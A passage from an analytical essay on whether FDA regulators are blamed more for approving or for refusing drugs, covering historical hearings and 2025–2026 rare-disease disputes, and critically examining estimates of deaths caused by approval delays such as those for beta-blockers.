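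Officials might lean this way if only the industry they regulate can expose their mistakes. In 1972 the economist George Hilton used the phrase "minimal squawk" for the behavior of regulators who keep companies quiet because they hope to get jobs in the industry. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) turned the idea into a model in which officials want to make good decisions but also want others, such as future employers, to think they are competent.

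An official who sets an electricity company's prices should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, so it would expose the mistake if the official was wrongly tough, but it would have no reason to point out that a generous decision was wrong.

Suppose half of officials are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are right only 60% of the time. If outsiders expect every official to follow the evidence, they learn nothing about ability from a generous decision, and still see a 50% chance that the official is able. They raise that estimate to 60% after a tough decision that proves right and lower it to 20% after one that proves wrong. An able official who has evidence of low costs can therefore expect an average estimate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%, after a tough decision. A less able official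 with the same evidence can expect only 44%, so a generous decision, which keeps the estimate at 50%, is safer for their reputation.

Less able officials who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes be generous even when their own evidence favours a tough decision. They can't always do this, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able officials would want to make some tough decisions to look able. Able officials always follow the evidence.

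Conversely, if outsiders learned only about the mistakes officials made by being generous, less able officials would be too tough. This fits Friedman's account of the FDA, in which newspapers report harmful approvals and ignore wrongful refusals, so a reviewer who is unsure of their own judgement can avoid exposure by refusing. If outsiders learned about every mistake, or about none, neither bias would appear.

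Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices, using data on 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a company's costs fall, a commission can make the tough decision to open a review to cut its prices. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with longer terms would worry less about their next job and so would open more of these reviews. If companies were bribing commissioners, longer terms should mean fewer reviews, because a corrupt relationship would have more time to develop.

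Reviews were more common where commissioners served longer terms. A six-year term instead of a five-year one raised the estimated probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where costs had fallen most, and zero where they had risen most. In states that shortened terms, the share of companies under review fell by about 20 points. Leaver drew the same conclusions in the version published in 2009.

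The records often didn't show whether the company or the commission had asked for a review, and companies ask for reviews when they want to raise prices. But customers paid less in states with longer terms, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year, which suggests that requests from companies don't explain the result. The working paper estimates the saving at about $20 per household a year, which seems too high because it assumes that a home uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At a more typical 10,000, the saving would be about $7.

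Longer terms also give commissioners more experience, which could make them more willing to open reviews. Leaver replies that reviews fell abruptly when states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. That is a reasonable answer, but only five states changed their terms during the main study period. The study also measured the length of terms, not complaints, so it gives more direct support to the idea that career worries soften regulators than to the idea that selective complaints do.

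Leaver mentions a related model from Canice Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), in which an agency's clients point out only the mistakes that hurt them. Someone wrongly refused a welfare payment will appeal, but someone wrongly granted one has every reason to keep quiet. An official who wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to give applicants what they ask for.

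A drug company applying to the FDA knows its own drug better than anyone and has the money to publicise a refusal, though Friedman thought people would dismiss it as greedy. Friedman, Leaver and Prendergast all describe officials who dislike criticism. They disagree about whether this makes officials too cautious or too lenient because they disagree about who notices mistakes and can make others listen. On this reasoning, we should expect officials to be too lenient about a drug if patients are campaigning for it and its side effects are hard to trace, as Avandia's heart attacks were.

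## Is it true that regulators are blamed only for approvals?

Critics' best-known evidence of asymmetric blame is a statement made to senators in 1974 by Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA. He said that in all the agency's history he could not find "one instance where a Congressional hearing investigated the failure of FDA to approve" a new drug. Hearings to criticize approvals had been so common over the previous ten years that nobody at the agency had tried to count them. He thought this made it very clear to officials that they would be blamed for approving drugs, not for failing to approve them.

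The remark is genuine. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* cites page 207 of the printed record of hearings that Senator Edward Kennedy chaired in 1974. The remark was very nearly true at the time, though it didn't stay true for long.

### Congress in the 1970s

The closest thing to an exception came in February and March 1973, when Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee spent five days examining the charge that the FDA was keeping good drugs from Americans. But Nelson's staff wanted to refute the charge, which Milton Friedman had publicised in *Newsweek*. Their main target was Sam Peltzman, an economist who had calculated that the 1962 amendments did patients more harm than good. Nelson challenged him to name "just one significant drug entity" that the British had and Americans lacked.

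Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, but said he was no pharmacologist and that his calculation depended just as much on drugs companies had never developed. Nelson told him his study was "totally useless" unless he could show that Americans were missing valuable drugs. Naming specific drugs was also risky. One of Peltzman's two examples was practolol, which British doctors later found could damage patients' eyes.

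Hearings on harmful drugs attracted much more publicity. A congressional aide told Seidman there was "no sense in having hearings unless you are going to get coverage", and injured patients and grieving families got it. The mood of the decade also mattered. According to a history from the National Academies, a populist Congress suspected scientific experts of being too ready to endorse new products. Seidman did find one drug, L-dopa for Parkinson's disease, that the FDA seems to have approved partly because members of Congress took an interest.

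So Schmidt was right about Congress. His own agency was more complicated, as he had discovered in a Senate hearing room that August.

### Reviewers who said no

Kennedy opened the hearing of 15 August 1974 by describing the complaints that the FDA was too slow and that it was too lax. His first witnesses were ten current FDA employees and one former employee, all under subpoena. According to the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974), he asked whether a superior had ever overruled them when they recommended approving a drug, and they said no. When he asked the same about their recommendations against approval, they generally said yes.

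One of them, J. Marion Bryant, had reviewed a heart drug called hexobendine. Its developers had given it to several hundred people, some of them prisoners, for about four years before adequate animal tests showed that it quickly caused cataracts in dogs. Bryant testified that a superior had asked him to remove an unfavourable memorandum about the drug from the files. John Nestor, who had helped expose a company's fraudulent data on an earlier drug, said that managers had moved him out of new-drug review in 1972. Since then he had done less than three months' work, while earning $36,000 a year.

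These officials said that refusing drugs had made their working lives miserable, whereas in Friedman's account an official who refuses a drug is safe. They had grievances and weren't a random sample, because Kennedy's staff had chosen them after weeks of reading FDA files. But later investigators supported part of their story. According to Seidman's summary of their 700-page report from April 1977, they concluded that managers had purged reviewers who took an adversarial view of drug companies, sometimes by unlawful means. The investigators thought the managers sincerely believed that drugs should reach the market more easily, and did not think that industry controlled the agency.

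The managers had some reason to believe it. Several FDA staff members told Seidman about an official who could block any heart drug and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

Schmidt (1985), in an interview with FDA historians, called the August hearing a "planned ambush" and said that the outside investigators had essentially confirmed his own finding that the charges were mostly baseless. His account is kinder to him than Seidman's summary of the investigators' report. He was more candid about the *drug lag*, the critics' name for the delay between medicines reaching patients abroad and reaching American patients. The agency had been denying the lag, but when he asked his staff whether there was one, he noticed "some eyes flickering around the table" and decided that the FDA should stop denying it.

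In the early 1970s, Congress pressed the agency to be stricter about approving drugs, while pressure inside the agency favored approval. The August hearing was, as Schmidt complained, another inquiry into drugs that had been approved too easily. But a reviewer deciding whether to refuse a drug had to worry about his manager's reaction as well as Senator Kennedy's.

### Patients who knew what they were missing

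Schmidt's remark was out of date within five years. In 1979 a House subcommittee on science held hearings on why drug approval took so long. *FDA Drug Approval*, a report to the subcommittee from Congress's auditors at GAO, put the average at 20 months, 17 of which were the FDA's own time. The auditors complained in their title that the process "Delays The Availability Of Important New Drugs". The subcommittee was investigating slow approval in general, without a scandal over a single drug to attract press coverage.

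AIDS activists publicly blamed the FDA for delay. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand of them surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month the FDA issued new rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. The protest wasn't the only cause, since the White House had already asked for something similar. But the complaints continued, and under a 1992 law drug companies began to pay for faster reviews. Olson (2002) traces that law to complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and the companies themselves.

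Many people with AIDS followed the research closely, knew the drugs by name and expected to die before the FDA approved them. Tommy's parents, in the essay about delay, had never heard of the drug that could have saved their son. Even some critics who thought the agency hopelessly cautious saw that this awareness made a difference. One complaint in a Cato Institute article was that patients could get the FDA to hurry only by forming vocal interest groups, as people with AIDS had.

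In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Daniel Carpenter, whose model of approval appears above, found evidence that this kind of pressure also worked for other diseases. With many clinical factors held constant, the agency reviewed a drug faster when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money and when the disease got more media coverage. The number of patient groups also mattered, though the effect was not linear.

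Review times did not detectably change with which party controlled Congress or the White House, or with how liberal or conservative the oversight committees were. This is some evidence against the view that officials mainly fear the politicians who oversee them, but it doesn't refute Schmidt, who was complaining about hearings. A hearing might still influence reviewers by getting a disease or a drug into the newspapers.

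Carpenter's result has another possible explanation. Rich patient groups also pay for research, and better research may produce applications that are easier to approve. His clinical controls account for some of this but probably not all. We also can't judge from a review's speed whether the decision was right. If the result holds, a patient's wait depends partly on how well other people with the same disease have organised, which has nothing to do with the probability that the drug is harmful.

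### Vioxx and the years after it

The FDA was still blamed for approvals in the 2000s. In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken for arthritis, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That November David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that his superiors had resisted his warnings. The Senate began another series of hearings in March 2005 (U.S. Senate, *FDA's Drug Approval Process*, 2005). In 2007 a House subcommittee was still asking whether the agency could keep drugs safe (U.S. House of Representatives, *Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug Supply*, 2007).

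As with Avandia, hardly any family could prove that the drug had caused a particular heart attack. But a trial had compared people on the drug with people off it, and an official had used the difference to estimate how many heart attacks the drug had caused nationwide. That credible estimate drew blame to the regulator much as an identifiable victim would have. An estimate of deaths from delay might have the same effect if anyone could produce one that both sides believed.

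If officials respond to blame, approvals should have slowed after 2004, but the annual totals aren't enough to tell whether blame had this effect. The FDA approved 36 new drugs in 2004, 20 in 2005 and 18 in 2007. However, the 2004 total was unusually high, and the FDA had approved only 24 in 2002, before the scandal. Companies may also have had fewer good drugs to submit after 2004.

*Arbiter of science* (2012) covers 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. It finds that companies with a high scientific reputation got faster approvals, especially after a major drug withdrawal elsewhere in the industry. Fear of blame may have led reviewers to rely more on reputation after such withdrawals. But the finding concerns the gap between companies, not the overall speed of review, and the data end in 2004, the year Vioxx was withdrawn.

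In 2008 Carpenter was still worried about pressure to approve drugs. He told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all started to criticise the FDA as a decision deadline approached. At about the same time the consumer group Public Citizen, which thinks the FDA is too lax, complained that Congress had held far fewer oversight hearings since 1992 than in the 1970s and 1980s. So I put little weight on the idea that Vioxx frightened the agency into a lasting slowdown.

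### Two disputed approvals

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young men. In 2016 the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a Duchenne drug from the company Sarepta whose main trial had only 12 patients. Many of the agency's reviewers thought the trial didn't show that the drug worked, but families campaigned hard for it. The FDA approved it that September, and Fortune (2016) called the decision a stunning victory for Sarepta and the patient groups.

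Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, had overruled her reviewers to approve eteplirsen. They appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who sided with her. The Pink Sheet reported that he did so partly because he did not want a political appointee to interfere in a drug approval. Ellis Unger, a senior official who opposed the approval, complained that Woodcock had met patient groups between six and 12 times very early in the review, according to BioPharma Dive. Her critics inside the agency thought her involvement had discouraged scientific debate. She may have judged the evidence differently, but she was clearly aware of the patients waiting for the drug.

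The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021 was received much worse. Before the decision, the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Most Controversial Drug Approval Decisions, From A To Z* predicted an uproar whether the agency approved the drug or rejected it. Ten of the agency's 11 outside advisers had said the data did not show the drug worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* recounts that the agency approved it anyway and about a third of the advisers resigned. Critics took the decision as proof of a bias towards approval. Biogen, the manufacturer, discontinued the drug in 2024.

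Aduhelm supports the claim that officials are blamed for approvals, but not the usual explanation that the blame follows a disaster like thalidomide. The outrage began before the drug had caused anything on that scale. Scientists were angry that the FDA had accepted weak evidence of benefit, which suggests that officials can damage their reputation by approving a useless drug as well as a dangerous one.

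### The rare-disease dispute of 2025 and 2026

Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor, had spent years criticising the FDA for approving drugs on weak evidence. In 2025 he took charge of its center for vaccines and gene therapies, under a new commissioner, Marty Makary. He resigned that July, after three months, in a dispute over the suspension of Elevidys, another Duchenne treatment from Sarepta, according to the BMJ Group's *Vinay Prasad leaves FDA again amid dispute over Huntington's disease treatment*. Patients had died of liver failure after taking Sarepta's gene therapies. On Friedman's account, an official who stopped a drug in those circumstances should have been safe from blame. The agency took Prasad back two weeks later.

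The FDA then issued a series of refusals. It refuses a drug by sending the company a *complete response letter*, a notice that it will not approve the application in its present form. Annie Kennedy of the EveryLife Foundation, which campaigns for patients with rare diseases, counted at least 23 such letters for rare-disease treatments between the start of 2025 and late February 2026 (*Testimony of Annie Kennedy*, 2026). She gave no figure for approvals over the same period, so we cannot tell from her count how often the agency refused.

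The fiercest quarrel was over AMT-130, uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, even though the FDA never sent a refusal letter. The disease slowly destroys the brain, and no existing drug can slow it. Surgeons deliver the therapy into the brain in an operation lasting eight to ten hours. In September 2025 uniQure announced that 12 patients on the high dose had declined 75% less over three years than similar patients outside the trial (0.38 points against 1.52 on a standard scale). The company expected to apply for approval quickly, but the FDA told it that these results would not be enough and recommended a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery.

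AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* sets out both sides. UniQure said the FDA had agreed in November 2024 to consider a comparison with outside patients, then changed its mind. An anonymous senior FDA official denied that the agency had ever promised to accept one. He did not dispute the 75% but doubted the outside patients were a fair comparison. Huntington's varies widely from person to person, so the two groups might have declined at different rates even if neither had been treated.

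The agency had other reasons for doubt. The trial compared AMT-130 with sham surgery for the first 12 months and showed no clear benefit in that period. After three years, the 12 patients on the low dose had not done significantly better than the outside patients. These results don't prove that the treatment fails, because a slow disease may need more than a year to show a difference. But a reviewer with no fear of blame could easily have wanted another trial.

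The FDA also refused RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, in July 2025, saying that the company's trial, which had no comparison group, was not adequate to show that the treatment worked. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the FDA's latest scandal says about Marty Makary's leadership* replied that tumors had disappeared in one patient in six, and accused Makary and Prasad of lacking urgency about a cancer that kills thousands of people a year. Tumors seldom vanish on their own, so the lack of a comparison group matters less here than in Huntington's disease. However, patients in the trial also took another cancer drug, which makes it harder to know what RP1 contributed.

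### A hearing about refusals

On 26 February 2026 the Senate's Special Committee on Aging held the kind of hearing that Schmidt had been unable to find, titled "From Regulator to Roadblock: How FDA Bureaucracy Stifles Innovation". In *FDA's handling of rare disease therapies criticized in Senate hearing*, Eglovitch (2026) reported that the Republican chairman, Rick Scott, and the senior Democrat, Kirsten Gillibrand, both criticised the agency.

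In this case, the patients harmed by a refusal could be identified. In November 2025 the FDA refused Biohaven's drug troriluzole for spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disease that takes away patients' ability to walk and speak. Jeremy Schmahmann, a Harvard neurologist who spoke for the patients, said that 300 who were stable on the drug would have to stop taking it, and that he had written six letters to the agency's leaders without an answer. The title of Fierce Biotech's *'Like talking to a brick wall'* is his description of talking to the agency's officials.

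Troriluzole had failed its first large trial, and Biohaven's later case for it relied on a comparison with patients outside the trial, as uniQure's did. A refusal over manufacturing is harder to defend by pointing to weak evidence that a treatment works. Cara O'Neill, a pediatrician whose daughter has Sanfilippo syndrome, a form of childhood dementia, told the committee that the FDA had turned down a gene therapy for the disease because of questions about how the company made the treatment. She said that the agency had raised no concerns about safety or effectiveness and could have settled the manufacturing questions while the review continued. She added that officials had been kind to her, but that this had not changed their decisions.

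Kennedy also complained that the FDA had held 65% fewer meetings of outside advisers in 2025 than in 2024. Seidman quotes an official in the 1970s who said the agency wanted outside advice partly as a way of "broadening responsibility". Leaders who held fewer meetings had fewer people to share the blame with.

Makary defended the refusals on television the same day. He said a randomised comparison had found no benefit from a treatment that researchers injected through a hole in the skull, yet "this is one of the drugs that we were pressured to approve". BioSpace's *Makary Defends FDA's Decision-Making Amid Contentious Rare Disease Rejections* reported that he also spoke of "moneyed interests" and disappointed investors. He did not name uniQure, but its shares fell 31% that day.

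### Two departures and their causes

On 6 March Makary announced that Prasad would leave again in April. When the market next opened, shares in uniQure and two other companies whose treatments Prasad's center had held back rose by more than 10%. On 10 March Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said he was investigating the refusals. He wanted the refusal letters and was considering calling Makary to testify, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Senator Investigates FDA Over Rare-Disease Drug Denials* (2026). Johnson told Axios that he blamed the agency's career scientists, whose "bias is 'no'", and thought Makary should overrule them (*The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted*). A spokesman for the health department replied that approvals were at their peak, and credited good science rather than "single-product lobbying campaigns".

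Makary resigned on 12 May, after 13 months. Rare diseases alone don't explain his departure or Prasad's. Prasad had also refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, a decision the agency soon reversed. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* lists several quarrels behind Makary's exit. President Trump had to press him to approve flavored vapes. Opponents of abortion wanted him dismissed because he had not restricted the abortion pill, and the FDA had approved a new generic version of it under him. There were fights over vaccines, and investors complained that the agency's decisions were unpredictable.

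Makary's opponents attacked him for approving one product and for resisting others. Nobody can measure how much each dispute contributed. But he got into trouble for saying no to the vapes, the flu vaccine and the rare-disease drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials rarely suffer for refusals.

There is also evidence against Johnson's explanation. In June a new acting head of the drug center, Michael Davis, wrote a memo about Tzield, a drug that delays type 1 diabetes. According to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026), his predecessor, Tracy Beth Høeg, had repeatedly overruled career scientists who supported an approval for the drug, and had not documented the evidence for her decisions. Høeg and Prasad were outsiders with strong views, and Prasad had argued for stricter standards long before he could be blamed for a bad approval.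 Their refusals may have come from conviction rather than fear of blame.

Policy has since moved towards the critics. On 14 October 2026 the FDA announced that it would "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, with more flexible reviews (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). The agency has had only acting commissioners since Makary left, and some analysts expect no permanent one before the end of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

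### Losses that nobody can bring to a hearing

In nearly all the cases where refusing a drug hurt officials, the drug had a name, an organised group of patients wanted it, and a company stood to lose money if it was refused. The patients supplied witnesses and the company could pay for a campaign. Neither needed to prove that the drug worked. Officials took the blame for holding back AMT-130 even though nobody yet knows whether it slows Huntington's disease, and therefore whether holding it back was a restrictive error.

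Where one of these ingredients is missing, refusal is much safer for the regulator. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States. Seidman explains that he found American doctors were generally unaware of the British drugs they lacked. Those drugs had names and manufacturers, but few Americans were asking for them. Wardell's evidence seems to have influenced FDA officials, who thought in the same medical terms as he did, but there is little sign that it persuaded anyone in Congress.

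Regulators are least likely to be blamed when their requirements stop a drug from being developed at all. If a company drops an idea because the trials the FDA would demand cost too much, it never applies, the agency never refuses, and the patients who might have benefited never learn what they lost. Peltzman tried to count such losses in 1973, and Nelson asked him to name one. Kennedy told the Senate in 2026 that 95% of rare diseases still had no approved treatment. Much of that is because the science is hard, but if strict requirements account for some of it, no witness could say which treatments were missing as a result.

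Schmidt remembered an old saying at the FDA that if both sides criticise you about equally, you are probably where you ought to be. This holds only if both sides are complaining about the same decisions. Patients and companies complain about particular drugs, but hardly anyone complains about the general requirements that stop companies from starting work on others. An agency could therefore be too lenient with a well-known drug while its general requirements are too strict for drugs that haven't been invented yet.

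## How many lives did slow drug approval cost?

Critics of the FDA have tried to count the losses from slow and strict drug approval, which no witness could describe to Congress. Some count the people who died while a drug that might have saved them awaited approval, a group they call the *invisible graveyard*. Others, starting with Sam Peltzman, estimate what patients lost because strict rules stopped companies from developing some drugs at all. There is good evidence that new drugs reached Americans later and in smaller numbers after 1962, but the evidence for the death totals critics usually quote is much weaker.

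### Multiplying lives by years

Most counts of deaths from delay multiply three numbers:

deaths = *L* × *T* × *s*

Here *L* is the number of lives the drug saves in a year, *T* is the delay in years, and *s* is the share of the delay that the regulator caused. If a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year arrives three years late, and the regulator caused a third of the delay, then the regulator's share led to 1,000 deaths. Popular versions tend to leave out *s*, which amounts to attributing the whole delay to the regulator.

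*L* usually assumes that every suitable patient takes the drug. No drug is used that widely in its first year, but this matters less than it seems to, because a delay removes one of the drug's best years rather than its first. Suppose a drug saves 100 people in its first year on sale, 500 in its second, and 1,000 in every later year until a better drug replaces it at the end of 1989. If it goes on sale at the start of 1980, it saves 8,600 people. If it goes on sale a year later, it saves 7,600, which is 1,000 fewer. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) relies on this reasoning when it treats a one-year delay as the loss of a full year's benefits.

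The reasoning fails when something other than approval determines how quickly patients get treated. Doctors had drugs for high blood pressure in the 1950s, but a survey in 1960–62 found that only 11.9% of people with the condition had it under control. After a national education campaign in the early 1970s, surveys found that 45% or more did. If the campaign would have happened at the same time, approving the drugs a year later would have caused few extra deaths, because the drugs were saving few lives before the campaign. Gieringer admits this, though he thinks the FDA may also have slowed the spread of these drugs by approving them only for severe cases.

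*T* depends on the date from which the delay is counted. A critic can count from when another country first sells the drug, a small study first suggests a benefit, a large trial proves it, or the company applies to the FDA. These dates can be more than ten years apart, and the choice also affects *s*. The agency is responsible for most of the wait after it receives a complete application, although even a perfect reviewer would need some time. Before then, some of the delay comes from trials that doctors would have wanted anyway, or from a company that was slow to apply.

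The formula also leaves out any harm that the delay prevented. Critics apply it to drugs that turned out to save lives, but the same rules also delayed drugs that turned out to be useless or dangerous. A fair total would subtract the deaths those delays prevented.

### Beta-blockers

The best-known death total concerns beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the FDA stopped approving them because they caused cancer in animals. In 1981 it approved one to prevent second heart attacks, and said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The Daily Signal concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting, which at 17,000 a year implies a delay of about six years. Townhall's *Here's Why I'm Concerned* (2011) has almost the same passage, but says the 100,000 "might have died".

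The 17,000 is probably too high. Gieringer cites a newspaper report from November 1981, the month the drug was approved, that gave the FDA's estimate as 6,500 to 10,000. Time's *Hope after heart attacks* quotes an official at the government's heart institute who said the drug could save 6,500 or more lives. By the magazine's figures, about 350,000 Americans survived a heart attack each year and about 10% of them, or 35,000, died within a year. To save 17,000 people, the drug would have had to prevent nearly half of those deaths, unless it also saved many people in later years. It is also unclear whether the 100,000 began with an FDA estimate, because the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headed "100,000 Killed" on 2 November, more than three weeks before it reported the agency's figure.

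The length of the delay is just as uncertain. The FDA approved one beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, but only for a few uses such as irregular heartbeats. It did not approve the drug for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, until 1973. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, call the evidence that propranolol worked for angina and high blood pressure "unequivocal", and the agency looks slow on those uses.

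Whether beta-blockers prevented deaths after a heart attack was a separate question, and the evidence came later. Wardell thought there were signs of a benefit by 1974. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol*, published in the *British Medical Journal* in September 1975, reported a trial in 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. The researchers thought their findings probably applied to other beta-blockers. They had planned to enroll 4,000 people but had to stop early because practolol was damaging patients' eyes, skin and the lining of the abdomen.

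American researchers set up a large trial of propranolol in 1977. In April 1981 a Norwegian team reported that another beta-blocker, timolol, reduced deaths, and the FDA approved timolol for this purpose seven months later. The American researchers ended their trial early because propranolol was working so well, and published the results in March 1982. 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises classic trials, describes the studies before the propranolol trial as inconclusive, with small samples and limited designs. That description is too harsh on the practolol and timolol trials, but it may fit the evidence from 1974.

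The death total depends mostly on which of these dates the critic chooses:

| Delay counted | Lives saved per year | Length | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timolol trial to approval (Gieringer) | 6,500–10,000 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |
| Signs of benefit in 1974 to approval (Gieringer) | 6,500–10,000 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |
| European sales in 1967 to US sales in 1976 (Econlib) | at least 10,000 | 9 years | at least 90,000 |
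| Mid-1970s to approval (The Daily Signal) | up to 17,000 | about 6 years | up to 100,000 |

Econlib gives only the dates and the yearly figure, so the 90,000 is that figure multiplied by the number of years between the dates. The dates also don't account for the approval of propranolol in 1968.

Only the first row starts from a trial that would clearly have satisfied a careful reviewer, and even that row assumes every patient would have taken the drug. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) shows that doctors were still not prescribing beta-blockers to many heart-attack patients 19 years after the approval. If we guess that half the patients would have taken timolol and that a good review needed three of the seven months, about 1,100 to 1,700 people died because of the delay. That is about 1% or 2% of the famous total, but still more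 than ten times the number of people Elixir Sulfanilamide killed.

Critics have an argument for counting the delay from an earlier date. Wardell and Lasagna report that large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped for a time because of tumors in one strain of mouse. Without that interruption, researchers might have proved the benefit sooner. However, the FDA had no authority over Norway, where the trial still took until 1981. American doctors could also have legally given propranolol to heart-attack survivors throughout the 1970s, though many were reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA had not approved.

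In 1978 Donald Kennedy, then head of the FDA, defended the agency's demand for long animal studies. He said that some beta-blockers now appeared to cause tumors, and that the policy had spared Americans "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* quotes Wardell's furious reply that practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year, and that doctors could now make its side effects trivial by comparison.

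Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims over practolol in Britain, 100 of them severe. If Wardell's estimate of 10,000 lives saved was right, practolol would have been worth having even if it had caused many times as many injuries. But if the FDA had approved the drug when Britain did, around 1969, American doctors would at first have used it for conditions like angina, because nobody had yet shown that it prevented deaths after a heart attack. For several years, Americans would have had the side effects, but most of the lives in Wardell's estimate would not have been saved.

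### Misoprostol and streptokinase

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants someone to publish a count of deaths from delay on the day the FDA approves each important new drug. Its main example is misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. The FDA approved it in December 1988 after reviewing it for nine and a half months. It was already available in 43 other countries. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. Misoprostol reportedly prevented 94% of the ulcers, so the institute calculates that 8,000 to 15,000 people died because of the review.

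Counting only the time the application spent at the agency avoids most of the argument over *s*. The institute also concedes that misoprostol might never reach everyone who needed it. More seriously, the institute treats a 94% reduction in ulcers as a 94% reduction in deaths, but many ulcers never bleed, and the ones that kill may be harder to prevent. If one in five people at risk took misoprostol and it halved their risk of death, the total would be about 800 to 1,600 deaths.

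The institute's figures for streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, are firmer because researchers had measured deaths directly. The drug reduced deaths in hospital by 18%. About 700,000 Americans a year went to hospital with heart attacks and 9% of them died there, so streptokinase could have saved about 11,000 people a year. The FDA took two years to approve it for injection into a vein, which implies about 22,000 preventable deaths. The FDA's own advisers had recommended approval six months before the agency granted it. Those six months are the hardest part of the delay to defend, and up to about 5,500 people might have died because of them if every patient would otherwise have received the drug.

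### Drugs that companies never developed

A drug that no company develops has no approval date, so this method cannot count the people it would have saved. Peltzman, a Chicago economist, tried a different approach in 1973. Before 1962, the number of new drugs each year had risen and fallen with the growth in demand for medicines. If that relationship had continued, companies would have introduced about 41 entirely new drugs a year after 1962, but they introduced 16 (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

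If the 25 missing drugs were useless, the 1962 amendments were working as intended. Peltzman used sales data to test this. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, doctors would have bought less of a drug once they had experience of it. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, both before and after 1962. He concluded that doctors had never wasted much money on drugs that didn't work, so the law could not have saved patients much.

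He then estimated how much consumer surplus patients had lost. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they did pay. A patient willing to pay $10 for a $6 drug has a surplus of $4, which disappears if the drug never comes to market. In Seidman's summary of the results, patients gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because companies faced less competition and could charge more. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything patients spent on drugs.

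He was more tentative about safety. He thought the amendments had so far neither prevented many injuries nor delayed any extraordinary advance. But he argued that patients would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs. The FDA had not delayed the first effective tuberculosis drugs, but to illustrate the harm a delay could do, he estimated that holding them back for two years would have killed 13,000 people.

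Peltzman's whole calculation depends on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. A doctor may see few patients with a given illness, and many of them will recover anyway, so a useless drug can sell well for years. Peltzman found that doctors wasted little on such drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's verdict that about a third of the drugs it let through before 1962 were ineffective. He told Senator Nelson that if a drug had scientific merit, "somebody ought to be buying it". Even if that is true, strong sales don't show that a drug has merit. Gieringer, who shares Peltzman's view of the FDA, points out that worthless patent medicines had often been extremely profitable.

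Peltzman's second test, which did not rely on sales alone, used drugs that the American Medical Association had rated ineffective. These drugs had been more common before 1963 and had lost market share after their launch, so doctors had learned something. Yet they made up a slightly larger share of drug sales after the amendments than before. If the law was meant to stop patients paying for useless drugs, it had not clearly succeeded by then.

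Other economists disputed Peltzman's methods at Nelson's hearings and in a 1975 comment in the journal that published his study. Another objection is that the law may not have caused the fall in new drugs. The fall began some months before the amendments took effect, and new drugs also fell in other countries. Companies may already have made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had also made patients more anxious about safety, so companies might have become more careful whatever the law required.

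Peltzman's model allowed for changes in demand, but not for most of these possibilities. His comparison with Britain addresses them better. The number of new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to Britain, where companies could draw on the same science and had also lived through thalidomide. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, later estimated that regulation had reduced the number of new drugs by 60%. Regulation therefore likely caused much of the fall, though probably not the loss of all 25 drugs a year.

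### Drugs that Britain had

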